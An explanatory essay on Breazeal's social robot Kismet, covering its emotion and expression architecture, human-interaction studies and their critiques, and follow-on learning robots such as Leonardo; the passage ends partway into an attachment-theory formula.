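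The drives change more slowly than the emotions. In *Affective Interaction between Humans and Robots*, Breazeal says that an active emotion returns to its baseline within a few seconds. A drive can stay out of balance for much longer, and while it does, a releaser for its current regime keeps supplying a tag with arousal and valence values. Too little stimulation produces low arousal and negative valence, which pushes the robot towards boredom and eventually sorrow. Too much produces high arousal and negative valence, which amounts to distress, while a drive in balance produces moderate arousal and positive valence. Breazeal calls this slow background the robot's "mood". It explains why a neglected Kismet could look sad for a long time without any new event.

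### The nine emotion processes

| Emotion process | Trigger | Response | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, frustration | Delay or difficulty in reaching a goal | Complain | Get the caregiver to do something different |
| Disgust | An undesired stimulus | Withdraw | Show the caregiver that the robot rejects it |
| Fear, distress | A threatening or overwhelming stimulus | Escape | Get away from possible danger |
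| Calm | A desired stimulus that stays | Engage | Continue the interaction |
| Joy | Reaching a goal, or praise | Show pleasure | Free the robot for its next activity |
| Sorrow | Long absence of a desired stimulus, or scolding | Show sorrow | Win sympathy and attention |
| Surprise | A sudden, close stimulus | Startle | Become alert |
| Interest | A desired stimulus appears | Orient | Attend to it |
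| Boredom | A desired stimulus is needed but absent | Seek | Explore the surroundings |

Breazeal treated interest, calm and boredom as emotions for convenience, though they are levels of arousal. She also intended that, once Kismet could learn, joy would reinforce whatever it had just done and sorrow would discourage it.

The functions in the table are largely social. Sorrow only makes Kismet look sad to attract a person, so it is no use to a robot on its own. Anger likewise produces a complaint, although Breazeal associates anger in animals with attack.

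In the first trials, Kismet showed disgust when a person overstimulated it and fear when a toy moved too much. By the time of the thesis, it showed disgust when a stimulus didn't suit its current goal, such as a toy when it was seeking a person. Too much stimulation of any kind now led to distress or fear. The new scheme seems easier for a stranger to follow, because people also grimace at things they don't want and shrink from things that come at them too fast.

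### The tired robot that missed a threat

Before using elicitors, Breazeal tried a simpler design that averaged all the incoming tags into a single emotional state. This failed when Kismet was tired and a threatening toy appeared. The high fatigue drive pulled arousal down and the toy pushed it up, which left arousal neutral and valence slightly negative. That state was too mild to trigger fear, so the robot stayed put when it should have protected itself.

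The table below reconstructs the problem. The toy's tag is Breazeal's. The other tags are invented, and so is the rule that fear's elicitor accepts only arousal above 500 with valence and stance both below −500.

| Source | A | V | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening toy | 1200 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Fatigue drive, high | −1200 | −200 | 0 |
| Social drive, in balance | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Average of all three | 0 | −200 | −333 |
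| Average of the values that fear's elicitor accepts | 1200 | −1000 | −1000 |

Plain averaging gives each influence less weight as the number of influences grows. The fear elicitor leaves out the fatigue and the pleasant company because neither is relevant to fear.

Breazeal also considered wiring certain releasers directly to emotions, so that a threat would always activate fear. This would have solved the problem of the tired robot, but she couldn't see how to fit the drives into it, because the same drive has to contribute to interest, sorrow or fear depending on its level.

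In her solution, an elicitor checks arousal, valence and stance separately, so in principle it can take the arousal from one source and the unpleasantness from another. As a side effect, Kismet could become afraid when something exciting and something unpleasant happened together, even if nothing in front of it was threatening. It is unclear whether this ever caused trouble in practice.

### Keeping anger apart from fear

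Breazeal found that a robot needed more than the two dimensions many psychologists use to describe emotions. James Russell's map, for example, has arousal on one axis and pleasure on the other. Anger and fear lie close together on it because both are unpleasant and highly arousing, but in their stereotyped forms anger leads to attack and fear to escape. A small change in arousal or pleasure can therefore trigger the wrong emotion.

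The stance dimension separates fear from anger, because fear involves withdrawal and anger involves approach. It also accommodates two expressions that have no place on Russell's map. Disgust becomes something like unpleasantness plus withdrawal, and a pleased but reserved expression, such as a sly grin, becomes pleasure plus withdrawal.

Breazeal presents her argument as an engineering one. She needed to keep two responses from triggering each other by accident, which doesn't require human emotions to have exactly three dimensions. She notes that the psychologists Craig Smith and Heather Scott had proposed a similar space for facial expressions, with pleasantness, attention and a sense of personal control as its dimensions. The match with Kismet's stance dimension is only rough.

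### Nine postures and one face

Kismet's face uses the same three numbers. Any combination of A, V and S is a point in what Breazeal calls affect space, and the software turns the current point into a facial expression by blending nine ready-made faces, called basis postures. Six of them sit at the ends of the three dimensions:

- high arousal looks surprised, and low arousal looks tired
- positive valence looks content, and negative valence looks unhappy
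- an open (approaching) stance looks accepting, and a closed (withdrawing) stance looks stern

The other three are for anger, fear and disgust. Blends of the first six could produce various unhappy faces, but not the snarl of rage, the grimace of terror or the lopsided curled lip of disgust.

The software calculates a contribution from each dimension and adds them up:

P_net = C_arousal + C_valence + C_stance

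C_arousal = α P_high + (1 − α) P_low

C_valence = β P_positive + (1 − β) P_negative

C_stance = F + (1 − δ)(γ P_open + (1 − γ) P_closed)

Each P is a posture, which means a set of motor positions. The coefficients α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current arousal, valence and stance. F brings in the three special postures:

F = f_anger P_anger + f_fear P_fear + f_disgust P_disgust

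δ = f_anger + f_fear + f_disgust

Each special posture has its own location in affect space. Its weight f is 1 at that location and falls linearly to 0 a short distance away. Breazeal kept these distances small so that no two special postures could be active together. When a special posture is at full strength, δ is 1 and the ordinary stance postures have no effect.

For the shaken toy, if the coefficients run evenly from 0 at −1250 to 1 at 1250, an arousal of 1200 gives α = 0.98, and a valence and stance of −1000 give β = γ = 0.1. If this point is close enough to the fear posture for a weight of 0.8, the face gets roughly 98% of the surprised posture's contribution for arousal and 90% of the unhappy posture's for valence. Its contribution for stance is roughly 80% terror, 18% sternness and 2% acceptance. As the person backs off, the point moves away from the fear posture, and the grimace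 fades before the wide eyes do.

In general, arousal lifted the ears and widened the eyes, and valence mainly changed the curve of the lips. A more open stance arched the eyebrows outwards and opened the ears. When an emotion was strong enough, Kismet's posture changed too. It sat up when aroused, slouched when tired, leaned forward to approach and shrank back to withdraw. Arousal also set the speed of its movements, so it turned towards a toy sluggishly when tired and darted when excited. Other systems needed the same motors. Speech took priority in controlling the lips, and a gesture such as a greeting could override the expression of a mild emotion but not a strong one.

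Kismet's face moved through a continuous space of expressions, so people could see a change while it was happening. Most expressive robots of the time switched between fixed faces, such as one happy face and one sad face. Someone who spoke soothingly to a distressed Kismet could watch its face relax. If the robot became more agitated instead, they could try a toy.

### What came from theory and what Breazeal chose

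Kismet's list of emotions comes mostly from the theory of basic emotions, which psychologists such as Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard support. On this view, we evolved a small number of emotions because each one prepares us for a recurring kind of problem. Kismet has the six that Ekman proposed: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sorrow and surprise. Breazeal drew on Plutchik, Darwin and Izard to define the function of each. Theorists disagree about which emotions are basic and even about whether any are.

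The idea of judging an event before reacting to it comes from appraisal theory, in which an emotion depends on what the event means for the creature's needs and goals. Klaus Scherer, one of its proponents, suggests that people assess how novel and pleasant an event is, how it affects their goals, whether they can cope with it, and whether it fits their norms and self-image. Kismet's releasers and tags cover simple forms of the first few. Breazeal concedes that many of Scherer's appraisals require social knowledge and self-awareness, which Kismet lacked.

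Breazeal took the tags from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis. Damasio studied patients with damage to a circuit that links the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. Their intelligence seemed intact, but they made terrible decisions and could agonize endlessly over something as simple as an appointment. He argued that they had lost access to their emotional learning, the likes and dislikes that people acquire over a lifetime and use to make choices. Breazeal borrowed the idea that perceptions carry an emotional label, but she wrote all of Kismet's tags by hand and left the learning of them for later.

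Breazeal also set each emotion's bias, persistence, decay, two thresholds and maximum activation by trying values until the robot behaved well. She took the list of emotions and the order of the stages from the theories, but chose the numbers by what looked right to her. For example, none of the theories implies that a threatening toy should have an arousal of 1200 rather than 900.

Breazeal could write the tags by hand because she had also built the releasers. She knew exactly what the "threatening toy" releaser responded to, so she could attach an unpleasant tag to it. If the robot had formed a concept by itself, the concept would have had no name, and she would not have known where to attach the tag. For new things, she proposed that Kismet learn its tags from the caregiver's praise and scolding, much as babies look at a parent's face to find out whether something strange is dangerous.

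### Velásquez's Cathexis

Kismet's emotion system is closely related to Cathexis, which Juan Velásquez had developed at MIT a few years earlier. *Cathexis* (Velásquez, 1996) also starts from the six basic emotions. Each emotion has its own "proto-specialist" (Marvin Minsky's term), a small process that detects the conditions that trigger the emotion. Following Izard, Velásquez distinguished four kinds of condition. Neural conditions include the effects of hormones and lack of sleep. Sensorimotor conditions include feedback from the face, posture and muscles, as when an angry person's change of expression and clenched fist intensify the anger. Motivational conditions include drives, pain and other emotions. Cognitive conditions are interpretations of events.

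In Cathexis, an emotion's intensity is its previous intensity after decay, plus the input from these conditions, plus excitation from other emotions, minus inhibition from others. The system keeps the result between zero and a ceiling. An emotion becomes active when its intensity passes a threshold, and it then affects the other emotions and the agent's behaviour.

The biggest difference between Cathexis and Kismet is that Cathexis allows several basic emotions to be active at once. Velásquez gives the example of the runner Uta Pippig just after she won the Boston Marathon. She was happy to have won, surprised because she hadn't expected to, somewhat sad that the race was over, and a little fearful because of abdominal pain during it. In Kismet, emotions compete and only one wins. Breazeal chose this so that people could read the face at a glance. Kismet could still show a sly grin, but the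 grin was a single point in affect space, not two conflicting emotions.

In Cathexis, a mood is activity in the emotion processes that is too weak to count as an emotion but makes one easier to trigger, whereas Kismet's mood comes from its drives. A Cathexis agent's temperament depends on its thresholds for emotions, so a timid agent has a low threshold for fear.

Breazeal also points out that Cathexis has no common currency like [A, V, S] to connect the appraisal of an event, the resulting emotion and the facial expression. She says it offers no method for generating expressions either, which seems a little harsh. In Velásquez's design, each emotional behaviour includes a typical facial expression, a posture and a vocal expression, and his test character, Simon the Toddler, had a different face for each. However, Cathexis has nothing like the continuous blending of Kismet's nine postures.

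Her last point is that emotions controlled less of Kismet's behaviour than they did in the robots Velásquez went on to build. In those robots, emotions determined most of the behaviour, which suits a machine that must find "food" and avoid danger. Kismet interacted with friendly people and spent most of its time content or interested, so its behaviour system made most of the choices and its emotions intervened when something went wrong. Velásquez gave emotions the larger role deliberately. *A Computational Framework for Emotion-Based Control* (Velásquez, 1998) connects them with perception, motivation, behaviour and movement, and *An emotion-based approach to robotics* (Velásquez, 1999) puts them "at center-stage", with a much larger role than helping a robot express itself. He later turned to learning, which Kismet lacked, with a doctoral thesis on affective learning, *When Robots Weep*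 (Velásquez, 2007).

### Could people read the face?

Kismet's interaction with its caregiver depends on people understanding its expressions. The early trials couldn't test this because the experimenter already knew what each expression meant, so Breazeal showed pictures of Kismet to people who had little or no familiarity with it.

Twelve children aged 12 and five adults took part in the main test. None of the adults had seen Kismet before, though some of the children had read about it in a magazine. Each person looked at seven colour photographs and chose the best label for each from a list of ten: accepting, anger, bored, disgust, fear, joy, interest, sorrow, stern and surprise. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

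In a second test, seven people (six children aged 12 and one woman) watched seven short videos in which Kismet used its body as well as its face. They chose from seven labels, so guessing would be right 14% of the time.

| Expression | Photographs, % correct | Videos, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorrow | 83 | 86 |
| Joy | 82 | 57 |
| Surprise | 82 | 71 |
| Anger | 76 | 86 |
| Disgust | 71 | 86 |
| Stern | 54 | not shown |
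| Fear | 47 | 86 |
| Interest | not shown | 71 |

These results are well above chance. Even for the frightened photograph, the worst of the set, eight of the 17 people chose the right label, which random guessers would manage about once in 10,000 attempts. (The percentages for the stern face fit 13 answers rather than 17, so some people may have skipped it.)

But random guessing is a very weak baseline. Someone who could see only that a face was unhappy could rule out joy and accepting, guess among the six unpleasant labels, and be right about one time in six. The list of labels also helps, since people who have to come up with their own word might never say "disgust". The test shows that people could tell Kismet's expressions apart when given a list, but not how they would have interpreted the face without one.

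Some people mistook Kismet's surprise for joy, and others saw anger or sorrow in its stern look, probably because of the knitted brows. Three people thought the frightened face was joyful, and three thought it was surprised. Breazeal attributes the answers of joy to Kismet's lips, whose ends curved up slightly where they met the motors. Kismet also had no lower eyelids, which people use to express several of the basic emotions.

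Breazeal reports another test that avoids the problem of labels. Ten people, half of them children, matched photographs of Kismet with twelve line drawings of human faces, so guessing would be right 8% of the time. All ten matched the angry face correctly, and at least seven matched each of the other basic emotions. The sly grin was the hardest, with five correct matches. This test has the opposite weakness, because a person can match two faces by the shape of their mouths without knowing what either one expresses. The two tests together are better evidence than either alone.

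On average, people identified 71% of the photographs and 78% of the videos correctly. Breazeal suggests that movement makes the expressions easier to recognize, but notes that far fewer people saw the videos. With seven viewers, one answer changes a score by 14 percentage points, and six correct answers out of seven are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. The videos also came with fewer labels to confuse, which further weakens the comparison. Breazeal also compares Kismet favourably with Feelix, a robot face made of Lego, for which adults averaged 55% and children 48% in a similar test.

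The uncertainty matters most for fear, the expression that warned a person to stop before the robot turned away. Fewer than half the viewers recognized it in a questionnaire that used still photographs. A caregiver might understand it much better than they did, because she would see the robot's head shrink back from the toy in her hand.

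## How people responded to Kismet, and who supplied the meaning

People who met Kismet in person had an advantage over those who labelled photographs of it, because they could say something, watch the face change and try again. *Regulation and Entrainment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Breazeal, 2002) describes two studies of such meetings. In one, women praised, scolded and soothed the robot. In the other, people held conversations with it, although it could only babble. The interactions in both studies went fairly smoothly, and much of the later argument about Kismet is over how much of that was due to the robot.

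### Hearing the tone without the words

Kismet could tell praise from scolding without knowing any words. The psychologist Anne Fernald had found that mothers speaking different languages use similar melodies with their babies. Praise has an exaggerated rise and fall in pitch. Prohibitions are low, loud and clipped. Soothing speech is low and quiet, with a long fall in pitch, and bids for attention rise in pitch.

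Breazeal's group trained a recogniser to tell these four melodies from one another and from neutral speech. The training material was 726 recordings of two women who often played with Kismet. The recogniser used only pitch and energy (roughly, loudness). A first attempt to sort all five classes in one step got at most 79% right, according to an earlier version of the paper, Breazeal's *Regulation and Entrainment in Human-Robot Interaction*. Soothing speech overlapped with quiet neutral speech, and praise overlapped with bids for attention. The final recogniser therefore worked in stages:

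1. Energy separated soothing and quiet neutral speech from everything else, with 93.6% accuracy.
2. Among the quiet utterances, a smooth downward slide in pitch indicated soothing, while neutral speech was flatter and choppier (80.3%).
3. Among the louder ones, low pitch indicated scolding and high pitch indicated praise or a bid for attention, with louder neutral speech as a third group (92.1%).
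4. To separate praise from bids for attention, the recogniser used the variation in pitch and the longest stretch that rose and then fell, which is typical of praise (70.5%).

Breazeal then tested the whole recogniser on 371 new utterances. The rows of the table show what the speaker intended, and the columns show how the recogniser classified the utterances.

| Intended | Praise | Attention | Scolding | Soothing | Neutral | Correct |
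|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 64 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 76% |
| Attention | 21 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 71% |
| Scolding | 0 | 1 | 78 | 0 | 1 | 98% |
| Soothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 13 | 81% |
| Neutral | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 52 | 84% |

Overall, Kismet classified 82% of the test utterances correctly. Its mistakes were mostly mild, and it never confused praise with scolding. Breazeal thought it would be very hard to get much better at telling praise from bids for attention without understanding the words. The same two women supplied both the training recordings and the test utterances, so the 82% doesn't show how well Kismet would do with a stranger's voice.

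### Repeating, mirroring and apologizing

For the study, Breazeal brought in women aged 22 to 54, some of whom had never met the robot. The sessions were held in English, French, German, Russian and Indonesian. She asked the women to praise, scold and comfort Kismet, to get its attention, and to signal when they felt it had "understood" them.

All of the people speaking to Kismet repeated themselves, with variations, until its expression changed in the way they wanted. When one woman asked "Who's the pretty robot?", Kismet lowered its head and looked sad. She said "Oh no" in a soft, low voice, then leaned far forward and told it in a high, excited voice that it was great. Kismet raised its head and smiled. She complimented it once more, its face became happier, and she signalled that it had understood.

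Several women also spoke more or less forcefully to get a stronger or weaker response. They distinguished a small smile from a grin, and a slight droop of the ears from a bowed head and averted eyes. One woman, speaking in an increasingly deep voice, asked Kismet whether it had "made potty" on the rug. Its ears fell, it looked down, and she said sorry. Several others stopped after a successful scolding and turned to the experimenter with an anguished look, saying they felt "terrible" or "guilty".

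The women's posture changed too. A woman would scold Kismet, it would dip its head, and she would lower her own head and scold it again more darkly, until both looked hunched and gloomy. When she praised it, both raised their heads and leaned forward. Breazeal calls this entrainment, meaning that the partners' behaviour becomes more synchronized over time. Only the woman could copy the posture she saw, though. Kismet lowered its head because the recogniser had classified her voice as scolding, and the system Breazeal describes has no input for a person's posture.

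These sessions clearly show strangers using Kismet's face as feedback, which the early trials could not show because the only person playing with the robot already knew what its expressions meant. They are weaker evidence that Kismet understood the women, because a person who keeps trying until the right expression appears will usually succeed even with a poor recogniser. If Kismet had picked one of the five classes at random each time, a woman would have seen the right response within five attempts about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). Breazeal gives sample sequences from three women, but no success rates or comparison with a robot whose face changed at random. Asking the women to signal when the robot "understood" may also have encouraged them to keep going until it seemed to.

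### Waiting for the robot's turn

Four people took part in the second study, two male and two female, aged 12 to 28. Breazeal told them that Kismet did not speak or understand English, and asked them to have a "play" conversation with it.

The main difficulty was timing. Adults usually start speaking about a quarter of a second after the other person stops, but Kismet needed at least half a second. To make up for this, it used some of the signals people use to manage a conversation. It looked away or leaned back before it babbled, and made eye contact again when it finished. Then it raised its eyebrows or leaned forward to show it was the person's turn. To pause without giving up its turn, it looked to the side.

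At first, people spoke in long sentences and expected an immediate answer. Kismet often interrupted them, partly because it could store only a limited amount of speech and responded as soon as it reached that limit. Within a few exchanges, people began to use shorter phrases, wait longer and watch for Kismet to raise its eyebrows, often speaking within a second of seeing it do so.

Breazeal counted a turn as clean if it had no interruption or awkward pause. She also recorded when the conversation broke down for several turns in a row. The table shows how long the conversation ran between these breakdowns, calculated from her start and end times. A plus sign means the session ended before the next breakdown.

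| Person | Turns | Clean turns | Stretches between breakdowns, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 83% | 13, 17, 19, 65, 37+ |
| 2 | 53 | 85% | 7, 21, 44, 37+ |
| 3 | 45 | 84% | 7, 26, 35, 41+ |
| 4 | 106 | 78% | 6, 15, 24, 53, 18, 58, 45, 80+ |

On average, 82.5% of turns were clean. Breazeal concludes that the smooth stretches grew progressively longer for each person, which is roughly right, though the fourth person's went up and down. The sessions lasted only about two to six minutes. Nobody tried the conversation with Kismet's eyebrows and eye contact switched off, so people might have adapted just as well to any slow partner. The people did the adapting, since nothing in Breazeal's account suggests that Kismet's own timing changed with practice.

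The transcript of the third person's session also shows that she supplied the content. She told Kismet several times that her name was Carol and asked it to remember her if they met again. It could not have done so, since Time's *The Machine Nurturer* lists remembering people among the abilities Breazeal still hoped to add. Later Carol asked whether they were having a conversation. In the well-timed exchange that followed, Kismet babbled, she asked "Is that right?", it babbled again, and she agreed that it was right and laughed. She knew it didn't understand English, so she was probably joking.

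### What children did when the robot failed

Unlike Carol, many of the children who met Kismet in the summer of 2001 did not have a working robot to talk to. Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist, had been studying children and computers since the late 1970s. In *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, she, Breazeal and colleagues describe how 60 children met one or both of the robots at MIT. The stated age range was 8 to 13, although several of the children they describe were five, six or seven. Each child played alone with a robot for about 20 minutes, then took part in an interview and a group session.

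Both robots were still under development and often malfunctioned. Kismet sometimes had trouble hearing, speaking or following people's eyes, and one of Cog's arms didn't work that summer. The children rarely gave up. They explained Kismet's failures by saying it was deaf, ill, shy, asleep or too young to understand. When its microphone was broken and it made incoherent sounds, a six-year-old boy who knew no Korean was sure it was speaking Korean. A 12-year-old girl first thought it was speaking French, then decided it was Spanish. When it said something like "Derksherk" to an eight-year-old boy showing it a toy dinosaur, he suggested it had named the toy or was trying to say "Dino". After it stopped talking, he concluded it liked his brothers better.

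Some children were gentle with the robot, and others were not. A ten-year-old girl apologized to Kismet for not having heard its answer and put her ear close to its mouth. Two boys got angry and pushed objects into its mouth, and one told it to shut up. Both kept trying to make it respond. A six-year-old girl baked it a clay birthday cake, asked whether the cake was good, and answered "Yep!" for it.

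Turkle and colleagues also tried explaining to children how Cog worked. Brian Scassellati, Cog's chief developer, thought it wrong for children to leave the laboratory believing the robot was alive. After 30 of the children had played with Cog, he showed them its computers and what its cameras detected, and then let them control its movements. The researchers had expected this to change how the children thought of Cog, but it had very little visible effect. One nine-year-old girl had earlier said Cog was alive because it moved on its own. After moving it herself, she said it felt *more* alive, "maybe because this time I got to move it". The researchers compare the explanation to telling a child that her best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses, which may be true but has no bearing on the friendship.

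This exploratory study described individual children but gave no counts of how many behaved in each way. It is also hard to tell what the children believed and what they were pretending. The girl with the cake presumably knew that it was clay. Some older children were clear about the robots' limits. A boy of 13 said that Cog could be a friend but not a good one, because it had no heart and couldn't feel pain, and his 12-year-old friend agreed that it could have "a broken eye, but not a heartbreak". Whether they were believing or pretending, the children supplied Kismet's side of the conversation, and could do so even when it couldn't hear them.

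### The objection: people do the interpreting

If a child can have a conversation with a robot whose microphone is broken, a smooth exchange is weak evidence about the robot's mind. Breazeal designed Kismet using Kenneth Kaye's account of early infancy, which leads to the same objection. In that account, the mother supplies all the meaning by treating her baby's coos and kicks as remarks. Carol and the children did the same for Kismet. Likewise, the designers of a brain-like AGI could not treat people's affection for it as a sign that its social drives were working properly.

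Some of the meaning did come from Kismet. Its sad face after a scolding showed the woman how the recogniser had classified her voice, and its raised eyebrows reliably meant that it was her turn. Breazeal had designed these signals to reflect the robot's internal state, and people who paid attention to them found it easier to interact with the robot. People went wrong when they read opinions about brothers into the babble, or took the drooping ears to mean that they had hurt someone.

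Turkle came to see this readiness to respond as a problem. She describes an elderly woman who confided in the robot Paro and tried to comfort it. Turkle argues that such machines press "Darwinian" buttons, for example by making eye contact, which makes people respond as though they were in a relationship. Paro "understood nothing", although the woman felt understood. Turkle objects here to the robot's lack of understanding, whereas the study with the children mostly concerned what they contributed to the interaction.

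Lucy Suchman, who studies how people and machines work together, objects to the way robots such as Kismet are presented. In *Subject objects* (2011), she discusses a staged encounter with Kismet as one of three examples. She argues that a laboratory robot appears to be an individual with a natural life of its own, although it depends on the continuing work of the people around it. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, she writes more generally that when this work is hidden, "humans disappear and artifacts are mystified".

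Breazeal had tuned Kismet's many settings by hand. During the children's visits, laboratory members were constantly working on the robots, and at least one roboticist and one researcher attended every session. If a child seemed anxious, they might ask what she noticed about Kismet. A short film of the child and the robot could easily leave out all this work. In *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary*, Suchman (2016) points out that most demonstrations are carefully set up to show off particular abilities. She prefers a video that some passers-by made of their meeting with Mertz, another MIT robot, which shows them doing everything possible to be good partners for it.

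Her criticism fits demonstrations and publicity better than it fits Breazeal's papers, which report the misread compliments and the interruptions. MIT News, for instance, called a bank of computers the "wizard behind the curtain" and left out the people who programmed them. Scassellati likewise mainly showed the children more of the machine. *Reconfiguring human-robot relations* (Suchman, 2006) calls for demystifying encounters with "socially intelligent" robots. The children's reactions suggest that explaining the hardware isn't enough to do that, though nobody tried showing them how much of the conversation they supplied themselves.

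### The reply: babies start this way too

Breazeal's theory of infancy also provides a good reply. Babies take part in exchanges long before they understand them. The MIT AI Lab's *Closing Address* gives Bateson's explanation that an infant can't pick out separate words, so it may treat a parent's whole clause as a single sound, much like its own coos, and join in a "dialogue" on that basis. A mother who hears a remark in a coo is mistaken, but her mistake is part of how the baby learns, because her consistent answers help it come to mean something by the coo.

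On this view, the women who exaggerated their praise until Kismet smiled were behaving like good teachers, and so was Carol when she shortened her sentences. People supplied most of the meaning in these exchanges, but that is then no criticism of Kismet, since adults do the same with babies.

This reply depends on the baby's ability to learn. To benefit in the same way, a robot would need the kind of learning Breazeal planned for Kismet, in which it would repeat the sounds that got its needs met. To progress to words, it would also have to learn that a sound can stand for a particular toy or person.

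The Kismet that people met could do neither. Discover reported that it "isn't really learning yet". According to Leonardo Digital Reviews, Breazeal had originally wanted a learning robot as much as a social one, but realized that people would need a way to follow what it was learning. She built the expressive face to provide this, but not the learning system it was meant to support.

The children often assumed that both parts were there. Many thought they had taught Kismet something. One nine-year-old girl, who had a six-week-old sister, believed Kismet spoke better after every child's visit and would keep maturing "inside". Parents rightly believe much the same about their babies.

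Even if Kismet had been able to learn, it probably could not have learned much from these children. On Kaye's account, learning requires consistent answers, but the children's answers depended more on the child than on the sound. One child heard Korean, another heard Spanish and a third heard "I love you" in the same kind of babble. The women in the tone-of-voice study would have been better teachers, because they corrected Kismet when its expression was wrong and often stopped when it was right.

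One could test whether a learning version of Kismet gave meaning to its own sounds by having a single caregiver respond consistently to two of them for some weeks, for example by bringing a toy after one and talking to the robot after the other, and then swap her responses. If the robot gradually swapped its use of the sounds too, they would have acquired a simple meaning for the robot, beyond whatever the caregiver heard in them. The swap would not have changed how Breazeal's original Kismet used its sounds.

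## Later robots with drives for novelty, comfort and attachment

In the early and middle 2000s, Breazeal's group used Kismet's successor, Leonardo, which could learn, as Kismet could not. Leonardo had 65 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), tracked the direction of a person's head, followed a pointing finger and understood a small set of spoken phrases. *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2007) describes the two drives it was given, novelty and mastery. Breazeal had listed something similar in her thesis as a possible extension to Kismet.

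### Novelty and mastery in Leonardo

Both drives run from 0 to 1, start at 0.5 and drift slowly towards 0. Any change in the robot's surroundings makes novelty rise for a while, and rarer changes have a longer effect:

t = 30 seconds / frequency of the change

If frequency is a simple count, the first opening of a lid raises novelty for 30 seconds and the tenth for three. Mastery measures how reliably Leonardo can do the tasks available in its current situation. If two tasks were available, and it had succeeded in three of four attempts at one and one of four at the other, mastery would be 0.5.

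The drives choose between three kinds of learning:

- After a sharp rise in novelty, Leonardo makes the latest change into a goal, such as having the lid open, and creates a task for reaching it.
- When mastery is low, it practises a task it already has.
- When novelty is low or mastery is high, it tries an action to see what happens.

Leonardo's drives only determine what it should work on next. They don't affect the reward, which is 1 when a task's goal is met and 0 otherwise. Other researchers of the time, by contrast, rewarded their systems for surprise itself.

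Neither of Leonardo's two drives needs a person, whereas Kismet depended on people. Someone can say "Look Leo" and name what has just happened, which makes a new task more likely, or can suggest an action, which Leonardo will probably try. If nobody is there, it carries on alone. Its drives also have no overwhelmed regime, so too much novelty never makes it turn away.

As with Kismet, Leonardo's face showed people its internal state. The robot looked surprised for two or three seconds when it created a task, frowned in concentration when it practised, and looked happy or sad at the result.

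Thomaz and Breazeal compared one session in which the robot Leonardo explored a toy box alone with one in which a person helped. The box changed between red and green when pressed. Its lid slid open only when the box was green and closed only when it was red. In about 50 actions alone, Leonardo created tasks for all four states, but each task was tied to the box's exact location. With a person, it created six tasks, five of them after actions the person suggested. It also learned that it could turn the box red whether the lid was open or closed. Because the person had moved the box around, it learned that the location didn't matter.

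One session of each kind is weak evidence, but a larger experiment followed. *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots* (Thomaz and Cakmak, 2009) describes how nine people taught Leonardo about a box that could change colour, open and play a song. For comparison, Leonardo also had sessions alone with the box, and the degrees of freedom in the paper's statistics imply that there were twelve.

| Measure (average) | Alone | With a teacher |
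|---|---|---|
| Actions before reaching any of the teacher's goals | 11.2 | 3.56 |
| Tasks learned | 10.4 | 7.55 |
| Starting states, out of five, from which it could later open the box | 0.58 | 1.56 |
| Actions needed later to turn the light blue | 2.66 | 1.69 |

Six of the twelve differences tested were significant, far more than would be expected by chance. With a teacher, Leonardo reached the interesting results sooner and became better at producing them, but learned a narrower range of things. Even then, it could open the box from fewer than a third of the starting states, and none of the teachers tried the song, the hardest task.

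The same drawback appeared with Junior, a small robot torso that learned what it could do to five objects. People were good at showing it rare effects, such as a lid that opened only from one angle, because they moved the box in tiny steps near the right position. But four of the 14 teachers never noticed that poking could tip some objects over, so they gave Junior no examples of it. Breazeal (2009), in *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, concludes that exploring alone is slower but gives the robot a broader set of skills, which a teacher can later build on.

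### Learning what to like from a person's face

Breazeal had proposed that a later Kismet learn its affective tags from people, as babies do when they check a parent's face. Psychologists call this habit social referencing. Thomaz, Berlin and Breazeal, in *An Embodied Computational Model of Social Referencing*, built such a system for Leonardo out of facial imitation, shared attention and a memory for feelings about objects. With details from MIT Media Lab's *Leonardo*, it works roughly as follows:

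1. Leonardo imitates a person's expression. In the robot, as to some extent in people, making a face brings on the state that normally goes with it, here a level of arousal and valence.
2. The person's tone of voice, whose emotional effect the designers fixed in advance, usually points the same way. Leonardo learns to connect the sight of the expression with the state.
3. The attention system works out which object the person is reacting to.
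4. The robot stores its current state as the tag for that object, and the tag affects how it treats the object later.

The third step is difficult because people look at each other as well as at the thing they are talking about. Leonardo keeps a score for each object. The score rises while either partner looks at the object and falls while neither does, with a further loss if they look at another object. Leonardo treats the object with the highest score as the topic, so a brief glance elsewhere doesn't change the topic.

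*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Leonardo learned that a Cookie Monster toy was "bad" and a Big Bird toy was "good". Breazeal would have had to write a tag for each toy for Kismet, but nobody had done so for Leonardo.

But the new tag's accuracy depends on a correct guess about what the person meant. If someone frowned at a message on their phone while the toy still had the most votes, Leonardo would attach the negative tag to the toy. The designers had also supplied the perceptual categories from which Leonardo assembled its objects, as well as the emotional meaning of a soothing voice. Leonardo learned a link between two things that its programmers could already identify.

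*Development of first social referencing skills* reports that another robot head learned to recognise expressions and use them for social referencing through a simple sensory-motor system, with no part dedicated to social interaction. The robot didn't need to know that its partner was an agent, but it did need a partner who "resonated" emotionally with its face, so the person provided some of the empathy that Leonardo's designers had tried to build into their robot.

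People can also communicate that something is good or bad without any emotion. Breazeal describes an experiment in which 36 people silently guided partners who were building a figure from coloured blocks, some of which were secretly forbidden. Their most common signal was to move good blocks towards the learner and bad ones away. When Leonardo took the learner's place, it worked out the secret rule by tracking these movements in 33 of 36 attempts with 18 new teachers.

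### Attached to a tree

Leonardo's drives sent it out to explore. Other researchers were more interested in what should bring a robot back, and turned to attachment theory, the psychiatrist John Bowlby's account of why young children stay close to the people who care for them. Arkin and his colleague Likhachev reduced it to a pull towards one object:

A = N × D × α × φ(C)

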